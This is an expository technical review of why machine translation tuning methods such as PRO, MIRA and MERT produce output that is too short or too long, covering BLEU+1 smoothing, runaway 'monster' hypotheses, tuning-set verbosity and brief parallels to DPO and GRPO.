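The smoothed objective explains only part of the shortening. Changing the objective shortened MIRA's output by about two words per hundred on every data set. The same change shortened PRO's output by two words per hundred on NIST, but by four and five on IWSLT, which has only one reference translation per sentence. Something in PRO evidently adds to the effect when there is only one reference.

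PRO and MIRA both optimised sentence-level BLEU+1 well, but this is a slightly different objective from corpus-level BLEU. With PRO, the system tuned to sentence-level BLEU+1 had a higher average sentence-level BLEU on all three tuning sets than the one tuned to corpus-level BLEU, for example 32.03 against 31.50 on IWSLT. Its corpus-level BLEU was lower, at 26.96 against 27.06. MIRA showed the same pattern on the two IWSLT sets, but on NIST its sentence-level version scored higher on both measures.

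The number of references matters partly because BLEU compares each hypothesis with the reference closest to it in length. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the references have 12, 15 and 17 words, and a 12-word translation receives no penalty. This rule also brings the reported ratio closer to 1, so the NIST ratio of 0.981 may understate how short the output was relative to a reference of average length. Nakov and colleagues give another reason, which is that the average of the sentence scores was within about a point of corpus-level BLEU with four references, but four or five points away with one.

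### Does PRO pick the wrong pairs?

PRO's second and third steps could favour short output in two ways. The 0.05 threshold might leave some sentences with fewer than 50 pairs, and if those sentences tend to have overlong hypotheses, they would be underrepresented in the pooled data. The preference for large differences might also fill the data with pairs that match an absurdly long hypothesis with a normal one, which would teach the classifier to prefer shorter output.

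Nakov and colleagues removed the threshold, then accepted pairs at random instead of taking the 50 largest differences, then did both. Across the three data sets, eight of the nine resulting length ratios stayed within 0.002 of the original. The ninth, from making both changes on IWSLT, rose from 0.958 to 0.967.

The paper calls these results inconclusive, but in the slides for their talk, Nakov and colleagues answered "no" to the question of a sampling bias. The gap between PRO and MIRA suggests that the "no" is too strong, though the gap could come from another part of PRO, such as the type of classifier or the reuse of hypotheses from all earlier rounds.

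### Does the smoothing favour short output?

Nakov and colleagues argue that adding one to the counts raises precision but doesn't change the brevity penalty, so the penalty has less relative weight. Smoothing also raises precision more for short hypotheses, because one extra match is a larger share of a smaller total. Both points are true, but they don't determine which hypothesis scores highest.

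The table below shows two pairs of hypotheses scored against a 10-word reference. The match counts are for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and the last two columns show the longer hypothesis's score divided by the shorter one's in each pair.

| Pair | Shorter hypothesis | Longer hypothesis | BLEU | BLEU+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 words; 7, 5, 3, 1 matches | 10 words; 8, 6, 4, 2 matches | 1.35 | 1.26 |
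| Two | 9 words; 8, 6, 4, 2 matches | 10 words; 9, 6, 4, 2 matches | 1.013 | 1.025 |

In the first pair, smoothing reduces the longer hypothesis's advantage, as the argument predicts. The two extra words add a match at every sequence length. Increasing the four-word matches from 1 to 2 raises BLEU a lot, but under BLEU+1 the count goes from 2 to 3, which raises the score less.

In the second pair, smoothing increases the longer translation's advantage. The extra word matches on its own but isn't part of any longer sequence that matches, so it lowers the other three precisions, and smoothing reduces that loss. Adding one to the counts shrinks both the reward for good extra words and the penalty for poor ones, so its effect on length depends on which kind the system can add.

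Most of the length shortfall remained when Nakov and colleagues ran PRO with unsmoothed sentence-level BLEU. The length ratio rose from 0.981 to 0.987 on NIST and from 0.958 to 0.970 on IWSLT, closing about 30% of the gap in each case. On reversed IWSLT it rose only from 0.952 to 0.953. The comparison is imperfect because, without smoothing, many hypotheses score zero and pairs of them drop out of the training data.

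Later work also found that smoothing had little effect on BLEU. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, tuned Chinese–English and Arabic–English systems with seven kinds of smoothing and with none. With a small set of features, they found no significant differences in test BLEU. Their add-one version didn't smooth single-word counts, and their optimiser maximised the expected score over 100 hypotheses per sentence, weighted by reference length, instead of learning from extreme pairs. They don't report output lengths, so smoothing may still have affected length.

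### Why scoring sentences alone favours short output

Nakov and colleagues suggest that a sentence scored on its own gains nothing from being longer than its reference, even when the extra words would raise the corpus score. They don't explain why the sentence should end up too short instead of the right length, but the lopsided peak is a likely reason.

Consider two sentences with 20-word references and 12 matching words each, whatever their length. One system writes 18 and 22 words, and another writes 18 and 18. Using single words only, the scores are:

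| Output lengths | Score on pooled counts | Average of sentence scores |
|---|---|---|
| 18 and 22 | 0.600 | 0.571 |
| 18 and 18 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

Pooling puts the first system slightly ahead because its total length is right, but averaging puts the second well ahead. A system can't predict exactly how many words a particular translator used, so some of its translations will be longer than the references and others shorter. If overshooting lowers the score more than undershooting does, a system gets the best average score by making its translations slightly too short. In practice, some of the extra words in long translations match the reference, which weakens the effect but need not remove it.

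### The repairs

Nakov and colleagues tried several changes to the score. Each cell below gives the length ratio on the tuning set, followed by the change in test BLEU relative to ordinary PRO.

| Change | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| No smoothing | 0.987, +0.13 | 0.970, +0.12 | 0.953, +0.04 |
| Grounded precision | 0.986, +0.17 | 0.975, +0.14 | 0.967, +0.30 |
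| Smoothed penalty | 0.988, +0.20 | 0.987, +0.04 | 0.991, +0.65 |
| Smoothed penalty, grounded precision | 0.992, +0.34 | 0.996, −0.01 | 1.003, +0.62 |
| Scaled reference | 0.984, +0.05 | 0.975, +0.05 | 0.972, +0.30 |
| Unclipped penalty | 0.992, +0.36 | 1.024, −0.71 | 1.033, −0.05 |
| Unclipped penalty, scaled reference | 0.993, +0.37 | 1.030, −0.92 | 1.037, −0.36 |
| Corpus-level BLEU | 1.000, +0.14 | 1.000, −0.14 | 1.000, +0.29 |

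Grounding subtracts the precision that a hypothesis would get with no matches at all:

(∏ (mₙ + 1)/(hₙ + 1))^(1/4) − (∏ 1/(hₙ + 1))^(1/4)

Under BLEU+1, a five-word hypothesis with no matches has a precision component of 0.23, and a 20-word one has 0.05. Grounding sets both to zero, which lowers the precision component of short hypotheses more. In the two toy pairs, it raises the longer hypothesis's advantage to 1.34 and 1.031.

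Nakov and colleagues use r + 1 in place of r in the smoothed penalty, reasoning that an extra match implies an extra word in the reference. But BLEU+1 also adds one to the hypothesis's total, so by the same reasoning the hypothesis should gain a word too. Song and colleagues added one to both lengths, making the penalty exp(1 − (r + 1)/(c + 1)), and found very slightly better agreement with human rankings of single sentences.

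The two versions push length in opposite directions. For a nine-word translation with a 10-word reference, the ordinary brevity penalty is 0.895. Song and colleagues' version relaxes it to 0.905, while using r + 1 alone makes it harsher, at 0.801. The repair by Nakov and colleagues therefore works by raising the target length by one word per sentence. That would lengthen the output whatever had made it short, so the repair's success is weak evidence that smoothing was the cause.

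Scaling the reference uses the result of the previous round. If the whole output was too short, the next round treats every reference as proportionally longer, which increases the penalty on short hypotheses. The paper prints the factor as c′/r′, the previous output length divided by the reference length, but that would shorten the references. With 950 words of output against 1,000 in the references, a 20-word reference would count as 19 words, and the penalty would weaken. Lengthening the references as described takes r′/c′, which would make the same reference count as about 21 words. The printed formula is probably a slip, since the name "inverse length ratio" and the longer output in the experiments also fit r′/c′.

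The printed version does match an earlier method with a different purpose. In *Maximum Expected BLEU Training of Phrase and Lexicon Translation Models*, He and Deng (2012) scaled the references so that their total length equalled that of the baseline output. This removed the penalty from the baseline, so that training would focus on finding more matches.

He and Deng also introduced the unclipped penalty, which keeps exp(1 − r/c) even when c exceeds r, so the factor rises above 1 and becomes a bonus. They reasoned that a long sentence can effectively earn such a bonus in corpus-level BLEU by offsetting a short one.

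The bonus made translations too long on IWSLT, and the single-word formula suggests why. With the ordinary penalty, an extra word beyond the reference length raises the expected score only if its chance of matching exceeds the current precision, say 60%. If the penalty is not clipped, that threshold is multiplied by (1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c is the output length. The threshold is then zero when the lengths are equal and only about 5% when the output is 10% too long, so almost any extra word raises the expected score.

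On NIST the output stayed slightly short. Having several references probably limits the bonus, because a longer hypothesis may be compared with a longer reference. With references of 12, 15 and 17 words, a 17-word hypothesis gets a factor of 1, but it would get 1.12 if the 15-word reference were the only one.

He and Deng combined both changes with their own smoothing and gained 1.1 BLEU points on German–English. When Nakov and colleagues put the same combination into PRO, it produced extremely long translations and lost seven points on NIST. He and Deng used the objective to train phrase and word probabilities, and left the feature weights, including the one on word count, to MERT. In PRO the objective set the word-count weight directly, which may explain the different results.

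### What the gains are worth

Nakov and colleagues recommend trying several repairs and keeping the one whose tuning ratio is closest to 1. Choosing this way among the changes to BLEU+1 gains 0.37 on NIST and 0.62 on reversed IWSLT, but loses 0.01 on IWSLT in the original direction. The link they claim between better length and a higher test score is loose. Corpus-level BLEU gave a perfect tuning ratio everywhere but was never the best choice for test BLEU, partly because the IWSLT tuning and test sets differ in verbosity.

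Corpus-level scoring has its own weakness, since the total length can be correct even when individual sentences are too long or too short. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues let a system delete whole source sentences. After tuning to BLEU, it deleted 8–10% of its input with no significant drop in the score. They proposed a stricter penalty that counts each output sentence's length only up to the length of its reference, so that extra words in one sentence can't offset missing words in another. Tuning to BLEU with this penalty almost eliminated the deletions.

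Repairing PRO raises BLEU by reducing the brevity penalty, which more than offsets a small loss in precision. On reversed IWSLT, the most effective repair raised test BLEU from 26.45 to 27.10 as the length ratio rose from 0.945 to 0.982. With the penalty divided out, the precision component of BLEU fell from about 28.0 to 27.6. On NIST, the best repair lowered the precision component from about 49.7 to 49.3.

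Readers might still prefer the longer translations if the restored words carry meaning. Nakov and colleagues measured every gain with BLEU and had no human judges compare the translations, so their results don't show whether the added words were meaningful ones like "not" or just extra uses of "the".

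## How can tuning run away to very long output?

Tuning can run away when an optimiser learns from translations that its own bad weights produced. This happened to PRO when Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, tried to fix its short output. They tuned only on the longest half of the tuning sentences, expecting longer output because adding one to the match counts matters less in a long sentence. But PRO's training pairs filled with nonsense translations about five times as long as the references.

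The experiments used an Arabic–English Moses system with four references per sentence, kept 1,000 hypotheses per sentence in each round, and ran for up to 25 tuning rounds. Averaged over three runs, PRO scored 44.70 BLEU on the test set after tuning on the longer half of the tuning sentences, compared with 47.80 after tuning on the full set. In a Spanish–English test, also with long tuning sentences, PRO scored 27.12 and MERT scored 29.63.

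### How the loop starts

In each round, PRO trains its ranker on the 50 pairs of hypotheses it has accepted for each sentence. The table gives averages over those pairs in one run on the long half.

| Round | Words, reference | Words, better hypothesis | BLEU+1, better | Words, worse hypothesis | BLEU+1, worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.5 | 45.2 | 52.5 | 44.6 | 37.6 |
| 2 | 53.2 | 46.4 | 52.8 | 70.5 | 14.5 |
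| 3 | 53.4 | 46.4 | 52.4 | 261.0 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 53.0 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 250.0 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 53.0 | 46.3 | 52.1 | 248.0 | 2.34 |
| 25 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 52.2 | 229.0 | 2.81 |

In the first round, the better hypotheses happened to be 0.6 words longer on average, so the ranker learned to favour length. But its pairs contained only hypotheses of about 45 words, so it couldn't learn how far the weight on length could rise before a new search produced much longer translations. In later rounds, the worse hypotheses grew to 70.5 words and then to 261.0, while their BLEU+1 fell from 37.6 to 14.5 and then to 2.19. Nakov and colleagues call these overlong, low-scoring hypotheses "monsters".

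The second jump is harder to explain. In round 2 the worse hypotheses were already 24 words longer than the better ones, so the ranker should have learned to prefer shorter output. One of the paper's sample sentences, whose reference has 23 words, suggests what went wrong. After round 3 the system translated it as a long string of function words, such as "of the that that the". After round 4 it produced about 150 words of unrelated phrases, including "December 7th 1941 in Pearl Harbor" three times, and after round 7 it went back to function words. The ranker may have learned to avoid one kind of nonsense by changing weights other than the length weight, and so produced another kind.

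The phrases that recur in the round 4 translation are all seven tokens long, counting punctuation marks, which is the maximum the system's table allowed. The weights evidently favoured the longest entries available, regardless of meaning. The same limit keeps the output from growing indefinitely, because each source word can yield at most seven tokens.

### Why PRO does not recover

An optimiser could in principle correct an overshoot in the next round, but PRO has trouble doing so because it keeps the hypotheses from all earlier rounds and accepts the pairs with the largest score difference. A good translation and a monster differ by about 50 BLEU+1 points, compared with 15 for the pairs in round 1, so PRO accepts pairs containing a monster first.

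By a rough calculation, a single bad round can supply all of PRO's training pairs until tuning ends. Suppose all 1,000 hypotheses from round 3 are monsters and no other round produces any. After round 3, monsters make up a third of the list, so about 2,200 of the 5,000 random pairs contain one monster and one ordinary hypothesis. By round 25, monsters are only 4% of the list, but there are still about 380 such pairs, and PRO needs only 50.

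Those pairs give the ranker very little information, because many different settings of the weights, good and bad, rank an ordinary translation above 250 words of nonsense. The pairs that would distinguish a good translation from a slightly worse one have smaller score differences, so PRO leaves them out. If the new weights lead to a different error, such as dropped words, the hypotheses with that error also have to compete with the old monsters for places among the 50 pairs.

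In the run that Nakov and colleagues plot, the tuning score jumped up and down and never exceeded the score of the default starting weights, so choosing the best round wouldn't have helped. By default PRO averages its weights over the rounds, which gave the mediocre final result.

### Is the objective to blame?

To test whether BLEU+1 caused the collapse, Nakov and colleagues again swapped the objectives of PRO and MIRA, this time tuning on the long half.

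| Optimiser and objective | Test BLEU |
|---|---|
| PRO, sentence-level BLEU+1 | 44.57 |
| PRO, BLEU+1 with smoothed penalty and grounded precision | 45.71 |
| PRO, pseudo-document BLEU | 21.35 |
| MIRA, pseudo-document BLEU | 47.80 |
| MIRA, sentence-level BLEU+1 | 47.59 |
| MERT, corpus-level BLEU | 47.53 |

PRO produces monsters with either objective, while MIRA works well with both. Giving PRO a pseudo-document had brought its output to exactly the right length on ordinary tuning sets, but here it gave by far the worst score. The paper doesn't explain why. The repairs to BLEU+1 that had lengthened PRO's output recovered about one point but did not remove the monsters. Nakov and colleagues conclude that the problem is specific to PRO, is not caused by the objective, and is separate from the bias towards short output.

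The swaps support this conclusion, but PRO alone isn't enough to cause the collapse. It did well on the full tuning set, and when it started from weights that MERT had found, it scored 47.55 on the long half without any monsters. When MERT started from PRO's weights, it scored 46.52 and produced monsters. The collapse therefore requires a push towards longer output in the early rounds, as well as a procedure that amplifies it.

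MERT can also get caught in a loop in which poor weights produce poor hypotheses, which lead to poor weights again. Hopkins and May report that this happened with hundreds or thousands of features, and BLEU stayed near zero in every round. With the small feature set used here, MERT was stable. It also keeps old hypotheses, but it measures BLEU only on the top-ranked hypothesis for each sentence, so a monster in the list has no effect unless the weights rank it first.

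MIRA's resistance probably comes from the way it picks bad examples. Cherry and Foster, in *Batch Tuning Strategies for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe a version that, like PRO, keeps the hypotheses from all earlier rounds. For each sentence it moves the weights away from one "fear" hypothesis, the one that maximises

model score − BLEU

A fear hypothesis must therefore be bad and rank highly under the current weights. Suppose a near miss has a model score of 10 and a BLEU of 0.40, while an old monster has a model score of −50 and a BLEU of 0.02. MIRA subtracts BLEU from the model score and picks the near miss, at 9.6, over the monster, at −50.02, because the current weights already give the monster a low score. PRO ignores the model score when it selects pairs, so it would pick the monster.

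### Which repairs work

Nakov and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. Most of the repairs restrict which pairs PRO can use, by capping the difference within a pair, removing hypotheses far from the average for their sentence, or sampling typical differences more often. The other kind accepts 50 pairs at random instead of the 50 with the largest score difference, and drops the usual five-point minimum difference. The third and fourth columns describe the worse hypotheses in the last round of the worst run.

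| Change to PRO | Test BLEU, long half (standard deviation) | Words, worse hypothesis | BLEU+1, worse hypothesis | Test BLEU, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.70 (0.27) | 229.0 | 2.8 | 47.80 |
| Length difference at most 5 words | 48.09 (0.02) | 47.0 | 37.8 | 47.73 |
| Length difference at most 10 words | 47.99 (0.03) | 48.5 | 35.6 | 47.80 |
| BLEU+1 difference at most 10 points | 47.94 (0.17) | 49.6 | 39.9 | 47.77 |
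| BLEU+1 difference at most 20 points | 47.73 (0.14) | 55.5 | 32.7 | 47.85 |
| No BLEU+1 outliers beyond 2 deviations | 48.05 (0.12) | 47.2 | 39.5 | 47.47 |
| No BLEU+1 outliers beyond 3 deviations | 47.12 (1.35) | 168.0 | 3.9 | 47.53 |
| No length outliers beyond 2 deviations | 46.68 (2.01) | 82.7 | 5.3 | 47.49 |
| No length outliers beyond 3 deviations | 47.02 (0.73) | 163.0 | 4.2 | 47.65 |
| Sampling by BLEU+1 difference | 46.33 (1.00) | 216.0 | 2.4 | 47.74 |
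| Sampling by length difference | 46.36 (1.28) | 201.0 | 2.9 | 47.78 |
| Random acceptance | 47.87 (0.15) | 48.5 | 42.9 | 47.59 |

The five-word cap works however many monsters are in the list, because a 46-word translation can never be paired with a 250-word one. Two monsters of similar length can still form a pair, but both score close to zero, so their scores usually differ by less than PRO's five-point minimum. The cap also preserves useful contrasts. In the last round, the accepted pairs still differed by 15 points, about as much as in the first round of the original run, but their hypotheses were now nearly equal in length.

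Outlier filters are less reliable because monsters change the mean and standard deviation that the filters use. Suppose a share p of the hypotheses are monsters of the same length, and the rest all have the same ordinary length. The monsters then lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations from the mean. This distance is more than three deviations only if monsters make up less than 10% of the list, and more than two only if they make up less than 20%. At a third of the list, they are 1.4 deviations away and pass both filters. The stricter BLEU+1 filter probably succeeded because it removed the first bad hypotheses while they were still rare.

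Length filters did worse than the strict BLEU+1 filter. Nakov and colleagues suggest that this is because lengths don't follow the normal distribution that length filtering assumes, and because PRO still accepts pairs by their BLEU+1 difference, so any bad hypothesis that gets through is likely to end up in the training data. The standard deviations were large, so these filters probably worked in some runs and failed in others.

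Sampling has the same weakness. About 2,200 pairs include a monster, so letting through only 2.3% of them fills all 50 places. Every combination of random acceptance with sampling or outlier filters got rid of the monsters and scored between 47.69 and 47.99.

Random acceptance seems to stop monsters from appearing. The worse hypotheses averaged 48.5 words, and random selection would have raised that average to over 60 if even one of the 25 rounds had filled the lists with 250-word hypotheses. But random pairs differ by only about five points, which gives the ranker less to learn from. On the full tuning set, random acceptance lost 0.21 BLEU, compared with 0.07 for the five-word cap. These losses are small, but they are part of why Nakov and colleagues recommend the length cap as the default.

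Another repair is to throw away old hypotheses. Dreyer and Dong (2015), in *APRO*, rank all pairs instead of a selected sample, and empty the accumulated lists after ten rounds to remove bad translations from the early rounds. This never lowered the final score and sometimes raised it. They also found that ordinary PRO depends heavily on its settings. On English–Swedish, most combinations scored between about 20 and 23 BLEU, but one scored 7.9. That run moved the weights halfway to their new values in each round, instead of the tenth of the way that Hopkins and May recommend. The paper doesn't report the run's output length, so it may have failed for some reason other than very long output.

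The original idea proved right once PRO was repaired. Nakov and Vogel (2017), in *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation*, capped the BLEU+1 difference at ten points and again compared tuning on the longest half with tuning on the full set. With four references, the longest half raised the length ratio from 0.972 to 0.980 and BLEU from 47.18 to 47.47. With one reference, it raised the ratio from 0.934 to 0.969 and BLEU from 28.88 to 29.51.

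### Failing at the proxy

The METEOR-tuned systems wrote too much because the metric rewarded extra words, or at least barely penalised them. PRO's monsters scored only 2 to 3 out of 100 on the metric PRO was tuning to. PRO was failing to raise its proxy objective, whereas tuning to METEOR exploited a weakness in the objective itself. A metric that correlated better with human judgements would not have fixed PRO, and a developer could have spotted the problem from the tuning score alone.

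PRO directly optimises only how well it ranks pairs, which is itself a proxy for the metric. Monsters make ranking easy, so the classifier may have done very well on its pairs while the translations got much worse. Nakov and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy, but later work on language models found a similar mismatch.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The usual recipe samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. With five samples per prompt, the trained model won 48.2% of comparisons on a benchmark that corrects for length. With 400 samples, where the worst response is much more extreme, it won only 42.0%. (The first figure comes from an earlier paper's version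 of the experiment.)

When Xiao and colleagues compared six ways to choose the pairs, the best–worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. Taking the best of all 400 responses and the worst of five raised the win rate to 49.1%. This resembles the cap on score differences in PRO, but there was no runaway, because the researchers built the pairs once, from the starting model. No choice of pairs made the model worse than before training.

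Newer optimisers can also change length in ways that the score doesn't reward. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for training language models, divides each response's contribution to the update by its length. Each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a wrong 100-token answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this makes wrong answers longer, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. In GSPO, a related method, correct answers dominate the updates, and the same division gives short ones more weight per token. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), this makes responses shorter and shorter.

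## How much of the length comes from the tuning data?

When the metric is balanced and the optimiser is sound, the tuning data largely determine the length. Tuning for BLEU with MERT makes the output about as long, relative to the source, as the references in the tuning set, and the system keeps roughly the same length ratio on new text. If the new references are longer or shorter relative to their source, the output has the wrong length even though neither BLEU nor MERT has failed.

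### How MERT copies verbosity

The length ratio is hypothesis verbosity (output words per source word) divided by verbosity (reference words per source word). On the tuning set, MERT brings this ratio close to 1. The weights then stay fixed, including the one on word count, and nothing in the system responds to the references of a new text. This gives a simple prediction:

length ratio on new text ≈ verbosity of the tuning set / verbosity of the new text

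Guzmán and colleagues tested how closely output verbosity follows the tuning set. They built Moses systems for Arabic–English and Spanish–English, with four tuning sets per language pair. From each set they took the shortest, middle and longest half of the sentences, and separately the least verbose, middle and most verbose half. They tuned three times on each half, both with MERT and with a version of PRO that has the fix for monsters.

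When the MERT-tuned systems translated their own tuning sentences, the verbosity of the output correlated with that of the references at 0.98. On unseen test sets, output verbosity correlated with tuning verbosity at 0.95 for Arabic–English with several references, 0.98 with one reference, and 0.97 for Spanish–English.

### When tuning and test data differ

Suppose the tuning references have 1.15 words per source word and the test references have 1.05. For 1,000 source words, the system writes about 1,150 words while the test references have 1,050, a length ratio of 1.095.

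BLEU's brevity penalty stays at 1 because the output is too long, so the score can fall only through precision. If output of the right length has 1,050 words and 630 of them match the reference, precision is 60%. Adding 100 words that match nothing lowers it to 630/1,150, or 55%. Precision for longer word sequences falls by about the same proportion, so BLEU falls by about 9%, for example from 30 to 27.4. If 60 of the extra words match, precision stays at 60% and BLEU hardly changes.

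With the two data sets swapped, the length ratio is 0.913 and the brevity penalty is 0.909. BLEU again falls by about 9% if the missing words would have matched the reference as often as the rest. If none of them would have matched, leaving them out raises precision enough to cancel the penalty.

Stymne (2017), in *The Effect of Translationese on Tuning for Statistical Machine Translation*, studied a real case close to this example, using news texts that exist in several languages and sorting them by original language. The texts have 0.88 German words per English word when they were written in German and 1.03 when they were written in English, so the translation is longer in both cases. Stymne tuned Moses systems to BLEU with MERT on 1,412 segments that shared an original language, then tested them on texts from one original language or from a mixture of five. The predictions in the table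 apply the formula above to Stymne's word counts.

| System | Original language, tuning | Original language, test | Predicted length ratio | Measured length ratio | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | German | German | 1.02 | 1.00 | 20.5 |
| German–English | English | German | 0.87 | 0.90 | 19.8 |
| German–English | German | mixed | 1.11 | 1.09 | 17.2 |
| German–English | English | mixed | 0.95 | 0.97 | 18.4 |
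| English–German | English | English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 21.0 |
| English–German | German | English | 0.85 | 0.89 | 19.5 |

Stymne ran the same tests for French and Czech, and the formula predicts all 24 length ratios to within 0.05. Where the mismatch is large, the measured ratio is usually a little closer to 1 than predicted, probably because the phrase table contains longer translations for some source texts than for others, whatever the weight on word count.

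Stymne also built a custom system that chose the weights for each test sentence according to its original language. On the mixed German–English test, it had a length ratio of 1.01 and scored 18.5 BLEU, compared with 1.09 and 17.2 for the system tuned on German originals. Lengthening the custom system's output to a ratio of 1.09 with words that matched nothing would lower its score to about 17.1, so the extra length could account for the whole difference.

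A human annotator saw no such difference. Of 100 segments from the mixed test, the annotator preferred the longer system's version in 12 and the custom system's in 11. The other 77 were identical or equally good. On the German-original test, however, where one system's output was 10% too short, the annotator preferred the system with the right length in 26 cases and the short one in 9. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one annotator and 100 segments of 10 to 15 words, but it suggests that BLEU penalizes moderately long output more than readers would.

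A length ratio of 1.09 is therefore not enough to identify the cause. He and Way measured that ratio for French–English after tuning to METEOR. Their BLEU-tuned system used the same tuning data and had a ratio of 1.00, so the metric caused the extra length in that experiment. Without such a baseline, a developer could easily blame METEOR for a mismatch in the data, or blame the data for an effect of METEOR.

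### Why PRO also depends on sentence length

PRO follows the verbosity of the tuning set much less closely. In experiments by Guzmán and colleagues, the correlation on the tuning data was only 0.44. PRO's length ratio also depended on the length of the source sentences, with a correlation of 0.67. Output was slightly shorter than the references after tuning on short sentences, and it grew longer as the tuning sentences did. On unseen tests, the correlation between tuning sentence length and length ratio was 0.64 for Spanish–English, 0.42 for Arabic–English with one reference, and 0.34 with several. Guzmán and colleagues attribute the effect to the smoothing in BLEU+1, which changes the scores of short sentences most.

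The Arabic–English results alone do not show that sentence length itself affects output length, because longer sentences in those data also have more verbose translations. PRO might have been reproducing only that verbosity. In the Spanish–English data, verbosity falls as sentences get longer. If PRO reproduced only verbosity, tuning on long Spanish sentences would have shortened the output, but the length ratio rose.

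The tuning data influences both optimisers less when there are several references. BLEU uses the reference closest in length to the hypothesis, so the optimiser has a range of acceptable lengths instead of a single target.

### Choosing the tuning sentences

If the tuning set affects length, a developer can correct the length by choosing different tuning sentences. The repaired PRO did better when tuned on the longest half of the sentences in an Arabic–English tuning set, and Guzmán and colleagues compared that half with other selections from the same set.

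| Tuning sentences | Length ratio, one reference | BLEU, one reference | Length ratio, four references | BLEU, four references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest half | 0.894 | 27.44 | 0.961 | 46.38 |
| Middle half | 0.950 | 29.11 | 0.977 | 47.44 |
| Longest half | 0.969 | 29.51 | 0.980 | 47.47 |
| Random half | 0.941 | 28.96 | 0.978 | 47.43 |
| Full set | 0.934 | 28.88 | 0.972 | 47.18 |
| Full set, repaired BLEU+1 | 0.979 | 29.68 | 0.991 | 47.61 |

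With one reference, tuning on the longest half of the data instead of the shortest raised the length ratio by 0.075 and BLEU by about two points. With four references, the ratio rose by only 0.019. Tuning on the longest half did nearly as well as tuning on the full set with a repaired BLEU+1, and it was about twice as fast.

Nakov and Vogel checked whether something other than length could explain the gain. The longest half has more words than the other halves, but the full set has even more and did worse. A better match of genre doesn't explain the gain either, because the full set is closer to the test set than the longest half is. Newswire makes up 45% of the test set, 46% of the full set and 63% of the longest half.

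They also found that selecting long sentences changed other feature weights besides the word penalty. For example, the system relied less on the feature that favours keeping the source order. They conclude that these changes together produce better translations, but the BLEU scores don't support this. With one reference, dividing out the brevity penalty leaves a precision component of about 31.0 for the full set and 30.5 for the longest half, so the whole gain in BLEU comes from the smaller brevity penalty.

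Selection is harder to use in general because the right choice depends on the optimiser and the language pair. With MERT, Guzmán and colleagues got the best BLEU in all nine comparisons when the tuning and test sentences were of similar length. For PRO, they recommend verbose tuning sets to make up for its short output, which they say means choosing long sentences for Arabic–English and short ones for Spanish–English. The Spanish advice is doubtful, since in their own results shorter tuning sentences lower PRO's length ratio for that pair. Selecting directly by verbosity worked better for Spanish–English, with 27.38 BLEU for the most verbose half and 27.07 for the shortest half.

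On Arabic–English with one reference, MERT's score was highest after tuning on the middle half of the data by verbosity (27.69), compared with 27.36 for the most verbose half and 25.89 for the least verbose. A developer could choose the half that matches the test set's verbosity, but measuring that verbosity requires reference translations, which don't exist for a new document. Guzmán and colleagues concentrated on the length of the source sentences because it is known in advance.

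Very long and very short sentences can also make poor tuning data. *Data Selection for Discriminative Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Song, Specia and Cohn, 2014) reports MERT tuning on random samples of 30,000 words from different length bands. For both French–English and Chinese–English, tuning on sentences under 10 or over 50 words gave worse results than tuning on an unrestricted sample. The best band was 30 to 40 words for French and 10 to 20 for Chinese, although the Chinese scores varied so much between samples that the ranking is uncertain. The source of the sentences could matter far more than their length. For Chinese, tuning on a professionally translated set gave 23.49 BLEU, while tuning on sentences of 10 to 50 words from a noisier collection gave 19.33.

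Neural translators can depend even more strongly on sentence length, but this dependence comes from their training data. In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained separate English–Czech models, each on sentence pairs from a single length band, using the Transformer, the standard neural design for translation. The model trained on Czech sentences of 71 to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) produced translations up to ten times too long when the reference had at most 10 tokens.

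Such models are an extreme case, because each had seen only one band of lengths. The experiment also suggests that joining short training sentences into longer examples can help. Variš and Bojar joined two or three shorter sentences into examples of 51 to 60 tokens. Models trained on these did about as well on test sentences of that length as a model trained on sentences that were already long. Joining about six very short sentences worked much less well.

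### Is the reference the right length?

All these corrections treat the reference length as correct. Guzmán and colleagues note that verbosity is "often a stylistic choice" by the translator and need not affect how fluent or faithful a translation is. A length ratio of 1.0 then means that the system's output matches one translator's verbosity, so the ratio is itself a proxy for the right length.

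Those habits can differ greatly. In *Original, Translation, Inflation. Are All Translations Longer than Their Originals?*, Rybicki compared the lengths of novels and plays with their translations in several languages. English translations tended to be longer than their Polish originals, and Polish translations shorter than their English originals. But different translations of the same work sometimes differed so much in length that they hid the effect of the language. In the most extreme case, W. S. Kuniczak's English version of Henryk Sienkiewicz's historical novels reached 170% of the original length.

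News translators presumably have less freedom than literary ones, but the same problem arises on a smaller scale. Papineni and colleagues advised using references by several translators so that differences in style would cancel out. They found that one reference per sentence was still enough to rank systems correctly if different translators had supplied the references for different texts. But tuning a system on such a mixture would push it toward the translators' average verbosity, which may suit none of the individual texts.

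Matching the reference length is also weak evidence of quality. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), the machine translations of 15 literary excerpts totaled 115,147 words and the human translations totaled 114,350, a length ratio of 1.007. Readers still preferred the human translations.

Sometimes a translation's purpose sets its length, as with subtitles, which have to fit a limited space. *Controlling the Output Length of Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes an English–Italian system built to keep its output close to the source length. It reduced the output from 1.06 to 1.01 times the source length. Human evaluators judged the ordinary translation better in 22% of comparisons and the shorter one better in 18%, a small but statistically significant loss of quality. Whether the shorter output is worth that loss depends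 on how strict the space limit is.

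## Why do neural translators favour short output when they search harder?

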